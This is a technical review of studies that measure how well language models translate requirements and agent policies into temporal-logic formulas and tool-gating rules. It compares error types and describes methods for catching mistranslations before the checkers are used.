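| Ma and colleagues | 112 aerospace requirements | 112 formulas from GPT-4o | two experts, against a reference | 56% |
| Yu and colleagues | an airline and a retail policy | 79 and 53 candidate rules | a program that does not read the policy | 37% and 13% |

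In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa took their requirements from seven published software documents. Each prompt contained two worked examples, and each model attempted every requirement five times, in separate sessions. The models chose their own propositions, and any formula with the right meaning could count as correct.

Danso and colleagues used 306 sentences based on *Little Tricky Logic* and 141 from textbooks, and gave the models a list of propositions. They tried three kinds of prompt: a short one, a detailed one with the grammar and semantics of LTL, and one in which the models had to write the formula as nested Python objects.

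Ma and colleagues collected their requirements from two spacecraft systems, one for finding the sun and one for propulsion. Two annotators wrote each reference formula independently, and a senior engineer reviewed the result. The set excludes requirements with explicit time limits, such as "within 5 seconds".

Yu and colleagues' preprint evaluates a system from the company they work for, Corners. They had gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model, extract rules from each policy five times. A program then tested whether each candidate rule could work with the available tools. A high defect count supports their case for the program, but the tests are mechanical, so anyone with the candidate rules could repeat the count.

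### Accuracy by model

The six models in Newcomb and Ochoa's study all date from 2025.

| Model | Correct on a single attempt | At least one correct in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% | 93% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 87% |

The models' ranking is less certain than it looks because there are only 15 requirements, and one that a model always gets right or always gets wrong moves its score by almost seven points. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differ by about one formula out of 75. Newcomb and Ochoa consider the single-attempt rate the most relevant for industry, because a developer given five candidate formulas needs to know some temporal logic to pick the correct one.

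Danso and colleagues report a much lower average, with only 24.37% of the formulas equivalent to the reference. This figure probably understates what the models can do. The counts in their appendix add up to 7,442 equivalent formulas, 8,302 that differ from the reference, and 8,926 that could not be compared because they were malformed or used the wrong propositions. Among the formulas that could be compared, 47% were equivalent. If every failed comparison is counted as an error, the share is still 30%.

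Two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, account for 94% of the failed comparisons. The appendix lists between 762 and 875 results for each of their prompt settings, for only 447 sentences, and more than half of these results are failed comparisons. This may be because a broken run was counted along with a working one.

Danso and colleagues say they exclude failed comparisons from their accuracy figures, but the figures for these two models include most of the failed comparisons. In one setting, Claude wrote 269 equivalent formulas and 145 that differed, so its accuracy under the stated rule is 65%, but the appendix gives 33%. The next table applies the stated rule to all the counts.

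| Model | Equivalent to the reference | Prompts tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 23% | short, detailed |
| GPT-4o mini | 39% | short, detailed |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47% | short, detailed, Python |
| GPT-4o | 52% | short, detailed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | short, detailed, Python |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60% | Python |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | Python |

The two models at the bottom of the table have an advantage because they were tested only with the Python prompt. Claude scores 63% on that prompt, 57% on the detailed prompt and 43% on the short one. Gemini 1.5 Flash scores between 45% and 49% on all three, so the Python prompt does not help every model.

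Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged whether a given trace satisfies a given formula, and was right in 98% to 100% of cases. It could therefore apply the operators almost perfectly when the prompt defined them in code, but nearly 40% of the formulas it wrote differed from the reference. Its difficulty seems to be translating the English sentence into a formula.

The appendix also contradicts Danso and colleagues' statement that models did slightly worse on sentences that call for past operators. All seven models average higher on those sentences. GPT-4o, for example, averages 63% on them and 52% on the others. These results give no reason to avoid past operators in general.

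### How much depends on the text

Two of the 15 requirements account for about 40% of the wrong formulas in Newcomb and Ochoa's study. Requirement 6, which permits a manual override except under two conditions, has 25 wrong translations out of 30. Requirement 8, which lets one user talk while the others only listen, has 22. The models translated the other 13 requirements correctly 83% of the time.

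The published success rates for requirement 6 imply that one model was right in four of its five attempts, another in one, and the other four in none. For requirement 8, one model was right in all five attempts, another in two, another in one, and the other three in none. Every model failed all five attempts on at least one of requirements 6, 8 and 15, but on no other requirement, and more attempts help little when a model misreads a clause the same way each time.

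Newcomb and Ochoa's difficulty ratings did not predict the results well. The models translated 98% of the "easy" requirements correctly, 64% of the "medium", 75% of the "hard" and 66% of the "very hard". All 30 translations of requirement 10, rated "hard", were correct. It requires a system to retry a failed setup until one of several stopping conditions occurs, and an implication with an "until" expresses that directly.

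Aerospace requirements are harder to formalize than the sentences in academic benchmarks. When Ma and colleagues ran nl2spec with GPT-4o on both, it scored 90% to 91% on the benchmarks and 56% on the aerospace set, even though the benchmark scoring was stricter, requiring an exact text match with the reference. The aerospace requirements average 43.7 tokens, compared with 15.3 for the benchmark sentences. Of the aerospace requirements, 63% have at least two layers of nested logic, compared with 10% of the benchmark sentences.

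With a plain instruction and no examples, GPT-4o translated 49 of the 112 aerospace requirements correctly, or 44%. DeepSeek-V3 managed 35%.

Security requirements may be harder too. Danso and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 56 of them and on 56 general sentences from their main test. They conclude that equivalence is 3 to 16 points lower on the security requirements, but their percentages do not support this when the model had a list of propositions. The counts in brackets are the ones that fit the published percentages.

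| Prompt | Security | General |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 53.1% (17 of 32) | 46.3% (25 of 54) |
| Instructions and three examples | 37.5% (12 of 32) | 53.8% (28 of 52) |
| Model revises its first answer | 59.4% (19 of 32) | 50.9% (27 of 53) |

Counting every item, Claude produced an equivalent formula for 21% to 34% of the 56 security requirements and 45% to 50% of the general sentences, so the security set was clearly harder for anyone who needs a usable formula for every clause. The security score is higher in two of the three rows, but the scores leave out 24 of the security requirements and at most four of the general sentences.

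### Counts by type of error

Newcomb and Ochoa gave each wrong formula one or more of nine labels:

| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Part of the requirement is missing | 32 |
| A proposition is badly formulated | 29 |
| The formula may be true when the requirement is violated | 23 |
| An expected temporal operator is missing | 18 |
| A proposition is defined but never used | 12 |
| A proposition is written in the negative | 8 |
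| The formula adds an implication | 7 |
| An operator is used incorrectly | 6 |
| The syntax is wrong | 2 |

These 137 labels belong to about 115 formulas. (The success rates by requirement imply 114 wrong formulas, and those by model imply 117.) Some labels concern style more than meaning. A formula that accepts exactly the right runs still counts as wrong if the model defined an extra proposition and never used it. About 25% of formulas count as wrong, but if all 20 labels for unused and negative propositions belong to formulas with no other fault, only about 21% have a wrong meaning.

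Ma and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's errors into five categories. When GPT-4o was given no examples, temporal misinterpretation and loss of nesting each accounted for nearly half of its errors. Omitting "eventually", as in Req01, is a temporal misinterpretation. Loss of nesting means flattening a layered requirement into a single list of conditions. The few remaining errors fell into the other three categories: inverted or misread conditionals, wrong propositions, and requirements that were ambiguous to begin with.

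About 12 of GPT-4o's 112 formulas were not valid LTL. Since none of the five categories covers syntax, these formulas must either be counted in a category that describes something else or be missing from the distribution.

Yu and colleagues counted faults of a different kind, which concern the fit between a rule and the agent's tools.

| Result for the candidate rule | Airline (79) | Retail (53) |
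|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Requires confirmation for read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
| Needs an argument that the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition that no tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Applies to every tool without justification | 11 | 2 |
| **All structural defects** | **29** | **7** |
| Names a tool that does not exist | 0 | 0 |
| Appeared in too few of the five extractions | 3 | 1 |
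| Merged with an identical candidate | 42 | 45 |
| Enforced as a rule | 10 | 5 |

(The rows add up to more than the number of candidates because the compiler repaired some defective candidates, which then appear again further down.)

All of the model's mistakes involved real tools, so a developer who checks only the names in a rule would not catch them.

The counts overstate the number of separate mistakes, because the model processed each policy five times and could repeat an error each time. The five airline rules with an unsatisfiable condition may all come from one mistake repeated in every extraction. The counts also miss some errors, because the program cannot check whether a working rule matches the policy. For example, it passed the basic-economy rule that also blocks permitted cabin changes.

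The larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, including a rule with an unsatisfiable condition. Argument mismatches occurred in 6 of its 91 airline candidates, a rate too close to gemma-4-26B's to show that the larger model is more reliable.

### Whether the errors make checkers too strong or too weak

Danso and colleagues' results suggest that models write formulas that are too weak more often than too strong, although they conclude that models tend toward "over-specification", which would make checkers too strong. They call a formula "sound" if the reference implies it, and "complete" if it implies the reference. On average, 34.45% of the formulas were sound and 31.51% were complete. Both figures include the 24.37% that were equivalent to the reference, so about 10% were strictly weaker than the reference and 7% were strictly stronger.

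Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on the 56 general sentences lean more clearly in the same direction. The published percentages imply that it produced 79 wrong formulas across all three prompts when given the list of propositions. Of these, 37 were strictly weaker than the reference, 15 were strictly stronger, and 27 were neither.

It is unclear whether the models tended to write formulas that are too strong or too weak, because the paper may have mixed up its labels. A footnote uses "completeness" for the implication that the paper's definitions call "soundness". If the percentages follow the footnote, the formulas tended to be too strong.

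The other formula studies don't show whether models more often write formulas that are too strong or too weak. Newcomb and Ochoa have a label for formulas that may accept a violation, but none for formulas that reject a compliant run. In the two examples that Ma and colleagues print, GPT-4o's formula is stronger than the reference for Req01 and weaker for Req02.

The rules in Yu and colleagues' study more clearly err toward blocking too much. Deadlocks, unsatisfiable conditions, needless confirmations and rules that cover every tool all tend to have this effect, and they make up 21 of the 29 airline defects and 6 of the 7 retail ones. However, the program checks for rules that cannot work and has no way to detect omissions that make a rule too weak.

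### Why the rates cannot be combined

It would be a mistake to average these results into a single error rate for language models. Suppose a model translates the refund clause but leaves out the exception for cancelled flights. Each study would record this differently:

- Newcomb and Ochoa would count a missing part of the requirement.
- Ma and colleagues would probably count a misread conditional.
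- Danso and colleagues would count a formula that is strictly stronger than the reference.
- Yu and colleagues would count nothing, because the rule works with the available tools.

The units also differ. A percentage of formulas gives every attempt equal weight, but an organization needs to know how many of its clauses end up with a faulty checker. If a model misreads one clause five times, it produces five wrong formulas, but only one clause has a faulty checker.

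Scores also depend on how the formulas are judged. People who judge by meaning can accept several readings of a sentence, whereas a model checker rejects any formula that is not equivalent to the single reference. This may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% in one study and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 50% on general sentences in another, although the models and sentences also differ.

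None of the three formula studies used policies written for AI agents. Agent policies contain many permissions with exceptions and many rules about who may do what, the features that made requirements 6 and 8 difficult. An organization's error rate could therefore be higher than the 25% that Newcomb and Ochoa found, or lower if its policy consists mainly of plain conditions and responses.

### Which errors recur, and which remain in newer models

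Wrong scope and nesting is a leading problem in two of the studies. Danso and colleagues name it as the main cause of failure for both their older models and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but give no count. In the aerospace set, it accounts for nearly half of GPT-4o's errors. Newcomb and Ochoa have no label for it, so its absence from their list doesn't show that models from late 2025 no longer make this error.

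Temporal operators are missing from some of GPT-4o's aerospace formulas, and Newcomb and Ochoa count 18 missing from the 2025 models' formulas. Misdirected conditionals also persist. Most of the 2025 models failed on requirement 6 every time, and an early version of Yu and colleagues' compiler produced rules that blocked the permitted case.

The studies disagree about how often models get propositions wrong. Ma and colleagues found that GPT-4o identified 98.5% of the propositions in the aerospace requirements. Danso and colleagues tested the same model on 144 sentences without temporal logic, and it matched only 73% of the expected phrases with a short prompt and 77% with a detailed one. Newcomb and Ochoa found that badly formulated propositions were the second most common error. The aerospace figure measures whether the model found each fact. Newcomb and Ochoa also judged how the model worded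 it and whether it packed several conditions into one proposition, so a model can do well on the first measure and badly on theirs.

Syntax errors seem to have nearly disappeared. They affected about 11% of GPT-4o's aerospace formulas but account for only 2 of the 137 labels for the 2025 models. Unlike GPT-4o, those models had two worked examples to copy, so the prompt may explain part of the improvement.

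A newer model does not always produce more accurate formulas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the reference for 46% to 54% of the general sentences when it had the list of propositions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% on the larger set that includes those sentences. With a sample of 56, the uncertainty is about plus or minus 13 points, so a moderate improvement could have been missed, but a large one is unlikely.

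None of the three formula studies tested a model released after 2025. The benchmark by Ye and colleagues includes newer models, but it uses signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and time limits. Its scores therefore cannot show whether newer models are better at ordinary LTL.

No study reports how often models confuse strong and weak until, leave out an exception, or reverse "only if". Studies count these mistakes under broader categories such as "temporal misinterpretation" and "missing logic". Measuring them would require sets of clauses that each test one distinction, and runs on which the right and wrong formulas give different verdicts.

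## Catching the errors before a checker is used

A checker with a reversed condition or a missing exception usually runs without an error message. To find the mistake, a developer has to compare the translation with something else, such as a second translation, the policy text, the agent's list of tools or the behavior of real agents. The comparison will miss any error that appears in both.

### Building the formula in layers

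Some methods try to prevent errors by not letting the model write the formula directly. In Req2LTL, the system that Ma and colleagues built, the model breaks a requirement into a tree and a program converts the tree into LTL. The tree contains scopes such as "always", relations such as "if … then" and "until", and atomic propositions. One of the paper's examples requires that, in valid mode, a temperature above 50 eventually turns on a warning light. The procedure has six steps:

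1. The model looks for a scope that covers the whole requirement, which here is the mode.
2. It puts "always" at the root and makes the mode the "if" part of an implication. If it finds no scope, it puts "always" at the root anyway.
3. It looks for a temporal operator in the remaining text and places the rest of the text under it.
4. It splits what is left at "and", "or" or "if … then".
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until each piece states a single fact.
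6. It rewrites each fact in fixed fields for component, variable, relation and value.

In Req2LTL, a program checks that each operator has the right number of branches before it writes the formula. Req2LTL matched the reference on 88.4% of the 112 aerospace requirements with GPT-4o and 86.6% with DeepSeek-V3. With GPT-4o, a plain instruction reached 43.8% and the best competing method 65.2%. All of Req2LTL's formulas were valid LTL.

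The tree format alone did not produce this gain. When the model wrote the whole tree in response to one prompt, its accuracy was 58.9%, compared with 65.2% without a tree. Removing only the program's structural check lowered accuracy by less than four points, but made almost 10% of the formulas invalid. Some of the gain may also come from the prompt's worked examples, which show common patterns in industrial requirements. They could teach the model conventions of the reference formulas, such as reading "will be set to" as "eventually".

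Steps 2 and 3 can introduce errors. In the warning-light example, step 3 removes "eventually" before step 4 splits the conditional, which the paper says produces "a nested implication under the Eventually operator". Read literally, that is G(valid → F(hot → warning)), which accepts a run in which the temperature exceeds 50, the light stays off and the temperature later falls. The correct formula is G((valid ∧ hot) → F warning). Step 2 adds "always" by default when a clause has no scope word. This suits standing requirements, but *no refund until identity is verified* also has no scope word, so the step could add an unnecessary "always" that turns the clause into a ban on all refunds.

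Ma and colleagues attribute the 13 remaining errors to ambiguity or missing context. In one, a control system must start adjusting its heading "as soon as possible". The model wrote F ("eventually"), but the reference uses X ("next"). Neither operator quite expresses the phrase, because F allows any delay and X rejects a system that needs two steps. Engineers corrected all 13 formulas within ten minutes by inspecting a diagram of the tree.

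The Python prompt that Danso and colleagues tested imposes a simpler structure, in which each operator takes a fixed number of arguments, but even the best models got nearly 40% of the formulas wrong. A tree prevents stray brackets, but the model can still put a conditional on the wrong branch, as ReasonSTL did when translating the antenna requirement.

### Translating the same clause several times

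A developer can have a model translate a clause five times and keep the most common version. Because the same rule can be written as many different formulas, grouping them by logical equivalence works better than comparing their text. This requires all five formulas to use the same propositions.

Voting works well against occasional slips. If a model translates a clause correctly 75% of the time and its errors are independent, at least three of five attempts will be correct 90% of the time. If it is right only 20% of the time, that falls to 6%. Voting therefore makes the result worse on clauses that the model usually gets wrong. Four of the six models in Newcomb and Ochoa's study mistranslated the manual-override requirement in all five attempts, so voting could not have corrected the error.

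Yu and colleagues' compiler extracts rules five times and takes a majority vote on each combination of rule type, condition and tool. Their experiments show that defective rules can pass this vote. When they kept the vote but switched off the deadlock check, the authentication deadlock reached the final retail rules. Switching off the argument check let through three airline rules with argument mismatches, and switching off the check for unsatisfiable conditions let through one rule with such a condition. Switching off the vote itself added one rule in each domain, and both added rules could function.

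Disagreement between attempts is useful even if the majority is wrong. If three translations of the refund clause use weak until and two use strong until, a model checker such as NuSMV can find a run on which they differ, for example "lookup, end". The developer can then ask the policy's author, who doesn't need to know any logic, whether an agent that looks something up and ends the conversation has complied.

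### Comparing the rules with the policy text

A reviewer can check whether each requirement in the text appears in the rules (coverage) and whether the text supports each rule (faithfulness). Palumbo and colleagues apply both checks to translated policies and note that a failure may come from an ambiguous source as well as from a bad translation. Exceptions and qualifiers need their own entries in the list of requirements. Otherwise, the refund clause counts as covered even if its rule leaves out cancelled flights.

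Mondl and colleagues automate part of this comparison. Gemini 3 Pro writes the rules, a program checks their syntax and logic, and a smaller Gemini model judges whether they match the text. Gemini 3 Pro then revises the rules using feedback from both checks. The paper reports how many agent runs the finished rules block, but not how many errors either check found, so its results don't show how well the judge detects mistranslations.

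Back-translation is another way to make the comparison. A second model receives the formula and the meanings of its propositions, and writes the rule in English. A reviewer then compares this sentence with the original clause. The second model does not see the policy, because it might then repeat the clause instead of describing the formula.

Back-translation should work well on reversed conditions. The formula G(within24 → refund) would come back as "whenever a booking is less than 24 hours old, issue a refund", which differs from *issue a refund only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours*. It is less suited to catching a strong until used in place of a weak one. Both ¬refund U verified and ¬refund W verified could come back as "no refund until identity is verified", which matches the clause. The reviewer can tell them apart by also asking the second model whether the formula accepts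 a run with neither a refund nor verification. These examples come from reasoning about the formulas, not from experiments.

### Keyword checks, and tests that hide the error

A program can catch missing qualifiers by searching for particular words. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's pipeline searches each access statement for ownership phrases such as "their own" and status words such as "pending". If a statement contains one and the code has no matching condition, the program reports the omission to the model, which gets up to three attempts to correct the code. With this check, the code kept all 14 ownership and status qualifiers, compared with seven for the direct prompt. The pipeline also wrote an active deny rule for seven of eight prohibitions, compared with three for the direct prompt.

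The keyword check covers only the qualifiers on its list, so it misses the omission of "during business hours". It can also introduce errors. For *doctors may edit any record except their own*, the code has to test that the doctor does not own the record. If the check looks only for a condition that the owner and the doctor are the same person, it may push the model toward the opposite rule.

The pipeline produced code that passed every automated check for 50.3% of the 372 statements, compared with 15.3% for the direct prompt. The gap is mostly because the direct prompt returned code for far fewer statements. On the 77 statements for which both returned code, the pass rate was 90.9% for the pipeline and 74.0% for the direct prompt.

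These rates depend partly on tests that the pipeline generates and then adjusts to fit the code. Suppose the policy is *team leads may approve leave for their team*, and the code lets any team lead approve any leave. A good negative test has the lead of one team try to approve leave in another. The faulty code allows this, so the test should fail and expose the error. But the pipeline treats any negative test that meets all the code's conditions as invalid and changes one of its values, perhaps the role from "team lead" to "employee". The code now refuses the request, and the test passes. The pipeline also adds values to positive tests until they meet every condition in the code, which can hide an invented condition. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge the risk of correlated errors and plan to generate the tests separately.

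### Checking whether a rule can work

A static check examines a rule without running an agent. Yu and colleagues' check uses the list of tools and two tables that people prepare in advance. One table lists the tools that can make each condition true, and the other lists the arguments that each condition reads. For the retail rule that blocked every tool until the agent authenticated the user, the check proceeds as follows:

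1. It looks up "user has not been authenticated" in the fixed vocabulary. The phrase is there, so the candidate survives.
2. The vocabulary makes the rule a precondition.
3. The first table lists two ID lookups that can authenticate a user. Both exist in the retail system, so the condition is satisfiable. In the airline system neither exists, and the check would reject the rule here.
4. It keeps only tools that exist. A rule may cover all tools only if its condition is one that can apply everywhere, as authentication can.
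5. If the rule were about confirmation, the check would now remove all read-only tools. This rule is about authentication, so they stay.
6. It removes any tool that lacks an argument the condition needs. Authentication does not depend on a call's arguments, so no tool goes.
7. It removes the two ID lookups, because a tool must not be blocked by the condition that only it can satisfy.
8. Ten tools remain, so the rule goes on to the vote. If none had remained, the check would have rejected it.

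Yu and colleagues measured each check's contribution by extracting one set of 69 airline and 46 retail candidates and processing it repeatedly with different checks switched off. The table shows how many rules the compiler produced and, in brackets, how many could not function.

| Check switched off | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 (0) | 4 (0) |
| Deadlock | 8 (0) | 4 (1) |
| Confirmation only for tools that change data | 8 (0) | 4 (0) |
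| Arguments | 10 (3) | 4 (0) |
| Satisfiable condition | 9 (1) | 4 (0) |
| Rules that cover every tool | 9 (0) | 4 (0) |
| Majority vote | 9 (0) | 5 (0) |
| Contradictory conditions | 8 (0) | 4 (0) |
| All of them | 14 (8) | 5 (3) |

Without the confirmation check, one airline rule required approval for eight read-only tools. The paper does not count this rule as unworkable, because an agent can still get approval.

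The zeros in the first row are weaker evidence than they seem, because the paper counts a rule as unable to function if it has a deadlock, an unsatisfiable condition or an argument mismatch, which are the defects the checks test for. The experiment shows that the checks are not redundant, but it cannot show that the remaining rules match the policy. For example, the inverted telecom rule, which banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, passes every static check.

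An automatic repair can also change a rule's meaning. The AgentDojo version of the compiler replaces "recipient unknown" with a broader condition that no longer exempts people in the transaction history, so the repaired rule can refuse payments that the original would allow.

Developers can check temporal formulas for similar faults with two queries to a satisfiability solver. The first query tests whether a formula bans an action entirely, by adding the requirement that the action happens at some point. For example, G(¬refund W verified) ∧ F refund has no solution if each step has only one event. The second query tests whether a formula can ever be violated, by searching for a run that satisfies its negation. For G(optout → F ¬marketing), no such run exists under the same assumption. Developers need to include this assumption in the queries, because otherwise the solver may return a run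 in which two events share a step.

For policies written in Datalog, Palumbo and colleagues describe checks that find contradictions, redundant rules and the conditions under which a rule blocks an action. They warn that these checks are not always complete for recursive policies.

### Four test runs for the refund clause

Evaluating a formula on hand-made runs tests what it means. The running example is *do not issue a refund until the user's identity is verified, unless the airline cancelled the flight*. Let "released" be true at any step where the agent verifies the user or a tool confirms a cancellation. The correct formula is ¬refund W released. The next table compares it with eleven wrong formulas on four runs that have one event per step. Bold marks a wrong verdict.

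| Formula | Mistake | lookup, end | cancel, lookup, refund | verify, refund, refund | lookup, refund, verify, refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬refund W released | none | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| ¬refund U released | strong until | **rejects** | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| F released | "eventually" for "until" | **rejects** | accepts | accepts | **accepts** |
| F refund → F released | order lost | accepts | accepts | accepts | **accepts** |
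| ¬refund W verified | exception lost | accepts | **rejects** | accepts | rejects |
| ¬refund W cancelled | verification lost | accepts | accepts | **rejects** | rejects |
| G(released → F refund) | condition reversed | accepts | accepts | accepts | **accepts** |
| refund → O released | "always" missing | accepts | accepts | accepts | **accepts** |
| G(¬refund W released) | "always" added | accepts | **rejects** | **rejects** | rejects |
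| ¬(refund U released) | negation too wide | accepts | **rejects** | **rejects** | **accepts** |
| G(refund → Y released) | "just before" for "earlier" | accepts | **rejects** | **rejects** | rejects |
| G(refund → Y(¬refund S released)) | new release for each refund | accepts | accepts | **rejects** | rejects |

Each of the eleven wrong formulas fails on at least one run. The more obvious pair of tests, "verify, refund" and "refund, verify", would miss six of them: strong until, the lost exception, the reversed condition, the missing "always", "just before", and the new release for each refund.

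A test set needs at least four runs to expose all eleven mistakes, because no single run can expose more than one of the following four. Strong until gives a wrong verdict only on runs with no refund, verification or cancellation. The formula without the exception is wrong only when a cancellation, but no verification, comes before the first refund. The formula without verification is wrong only when a verification, but no cancellation, comes before the first refund. The formula that ignores order is wrong only on runs that violate the clause.

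Passing these four runs doesn't prove that a formula is correct. A translator could add an invented duty to pay a refund after every cancellation to the correct formula without changing any of the four verdicts. A fifth run, "verify, cancel, end", exposes that duty, and also exposes an invented duty to pay a refund after verification. If the policy's author wants the exception to end when the airline reinstates the flight, the correct formula changes and the set also needs the run "cancel, reinstate, refund".

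The checker's code needs tests on full records. In one test record, the identity lookup finds nobody and the agent pays the refund anyway. In another, the agent only writes that it has verified the customer. Even a correct formula accepts both records if the code wrongly labels the failed lookup and the written claim as verifications.

A person should decide the correct verdict for each test run, because a model that derives the runs from a faulty formula will label them according to that formula. Models also make mistakes with correct formulas. When Danso and colleagues asked models to write runs that satisfy or violate a given formula, F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were generally between 55% and 70%. Violating runs were harder to write than satisfying ones, yet they are the ones that reveal when a checker is too weak. With the Python prompt, the models on average accepted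 78.0% of satisfying runs and rejected 81.3% of violating ones, although Gemini 2.5 Flash made almost no mistakes.

### Replaying recorded conversations

Hand-made runs cover only situations that someone has thought of, so Yu and colleagues also replay their rules over recorded conversations of an agent that had no gate. They select the conversations in which the agent completed its task, apply the rules to each tool call in order, and count how often each rule would have refused each tool. They flag a rule-tool pair if the rule would have refused at least 90% of the calls to that tool. The replay needs no language model, and the gate takes about three microseconds per decision.

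The developers caught the inverted telecom rule this way. It refused 47 of 49 payment requests but no calls to resume a customer's line, so they could remove one tool from the rule and keep the other. The threshold is below 100% because the rule allowed two payment requests, and a 100% threshold would have missed the fault.

The replay flagged none of the finished airline or retail rules. Flight bookings had the highest refusal rate, with 5 of 6 calls refused. The rules also refused 31 of 43 flight changes and 12 of 38 cancellations of pending retail orders. Most of these refusals occurred because the customer had said "yes" once and the agent then changed the database twice. The tool for sending certificates did not appear in any successful conversation, so the replay provides no evidence about that binding.

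The 90% threshold also missed a known error, the basic-economy ban that blocks permitted cabin changes. The ban refused 15 calls, about 35% of the calls to this tool in successful conversations. A person who read the refused calls could have seen what they had in common.

A successful run may break the policy, because a benchmark usually judges success by the final state of the database. When each change needed its own confirmation, 52 of the 239 successful retail runs and 17 of the 98 successful airline runs contained a violation. If an agent regularly paid refunds to the right people without verifying them, a correct refund rule would block nearly all of its successful calls, and the replay would flag the rule. A flag is therefore a reason to read the calls, but the rule may still be correct.

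The replay also cannot show what a live agent would do after a refusal, because the recording continues as if the call had gone through. For example, the airline confirmation rule refused most bookings on replay, but a live agent can ask for the missing confirmation and try again.

Across all test conditions, the rules written by Mondl and colleagues blocked 352 of the 358 runs in which an agent tried to change a medical record. They present this as evidence of wide coverage, but Yu and colleagues' standard would call for an investigation of such a high rate. The two cases are not fully comparable, because Mondl and colleagues did not restrict the replay to successful runs. Still, two of their rules, one about restating the patient's identity and one about confirmation, fired exactly 416 times each. Someone should check whether an agent in this benchmark can ever satisfy them.

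Replaying successful runs mainly finds rules that are too strong. A prohibition that never applies because of an argument mismatch blocks no calls, so it looks the same as a correct rule that the agent never broke. To find rules that are too weak, a developer needs runs with known violations or a second review of calls that the checker accepted.

Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a second opinion on 160 calls that their hand-written checker had judged. Of the 77 disagreements, 30 were errors by Claude according to the transcript, 43 depended on how one reads the confirmation clause, three were errors by the checker, and one remained unresolved. The checker's three errors exposed the two rules it lacked. When given the whole policy, Claude flagged another 14 calls under clauses that the checker did not cover. A model judge can therefore help people find omissions, but someone has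 to check its objections against the transcript.

### Which method catches which error

In the table, "yes" means the method should normally expose or prevent the error, "partly" means it does so only in some cases, and "no" means it gives little help. **M** marks a result that a study measured or observed in actual translations, and **I** marks an inference from how the method works. "Text" includes coverage checks, back-translation and keyword checks. "Replay" means replaying successful runs, including reading the refused calls.

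| Error | Layered translation | Voting | Text | Static checks | Hand-made runs | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong until for weak until | no (I) | partly (I) | partly (I) | no (I) | yes (I) | partly (I) |
| Wrong operator or nesting | partly (M) | partly (I) | partly (I) | partly (I) | yes (I) | partly (I) |
| Reversed condition | partly (M) | partly (I) | yes (I) | no (M) | yes (I) | yes (M) |
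| Missing exception | partly (I) | partly (I) | partly (I) | no (M) | yes (I) | partly (M) |
| Missing restriction | partly (I) | partly (I) | partly (M) | no (M) | yes (I) | no (I) |
| Deadlock or unsatisfiable condition | no (I) | no (M) | partly (I) | yes (M) | yes (I) | yes (I) |
| Argument mismatch | no (I) | no (M) | no (I) | yes (M) | yes (I) | partly (I) |
| Ambiguous clause | no (M) | partly (I) | partly (I) | no (I) | partly (I) | partly (M) |
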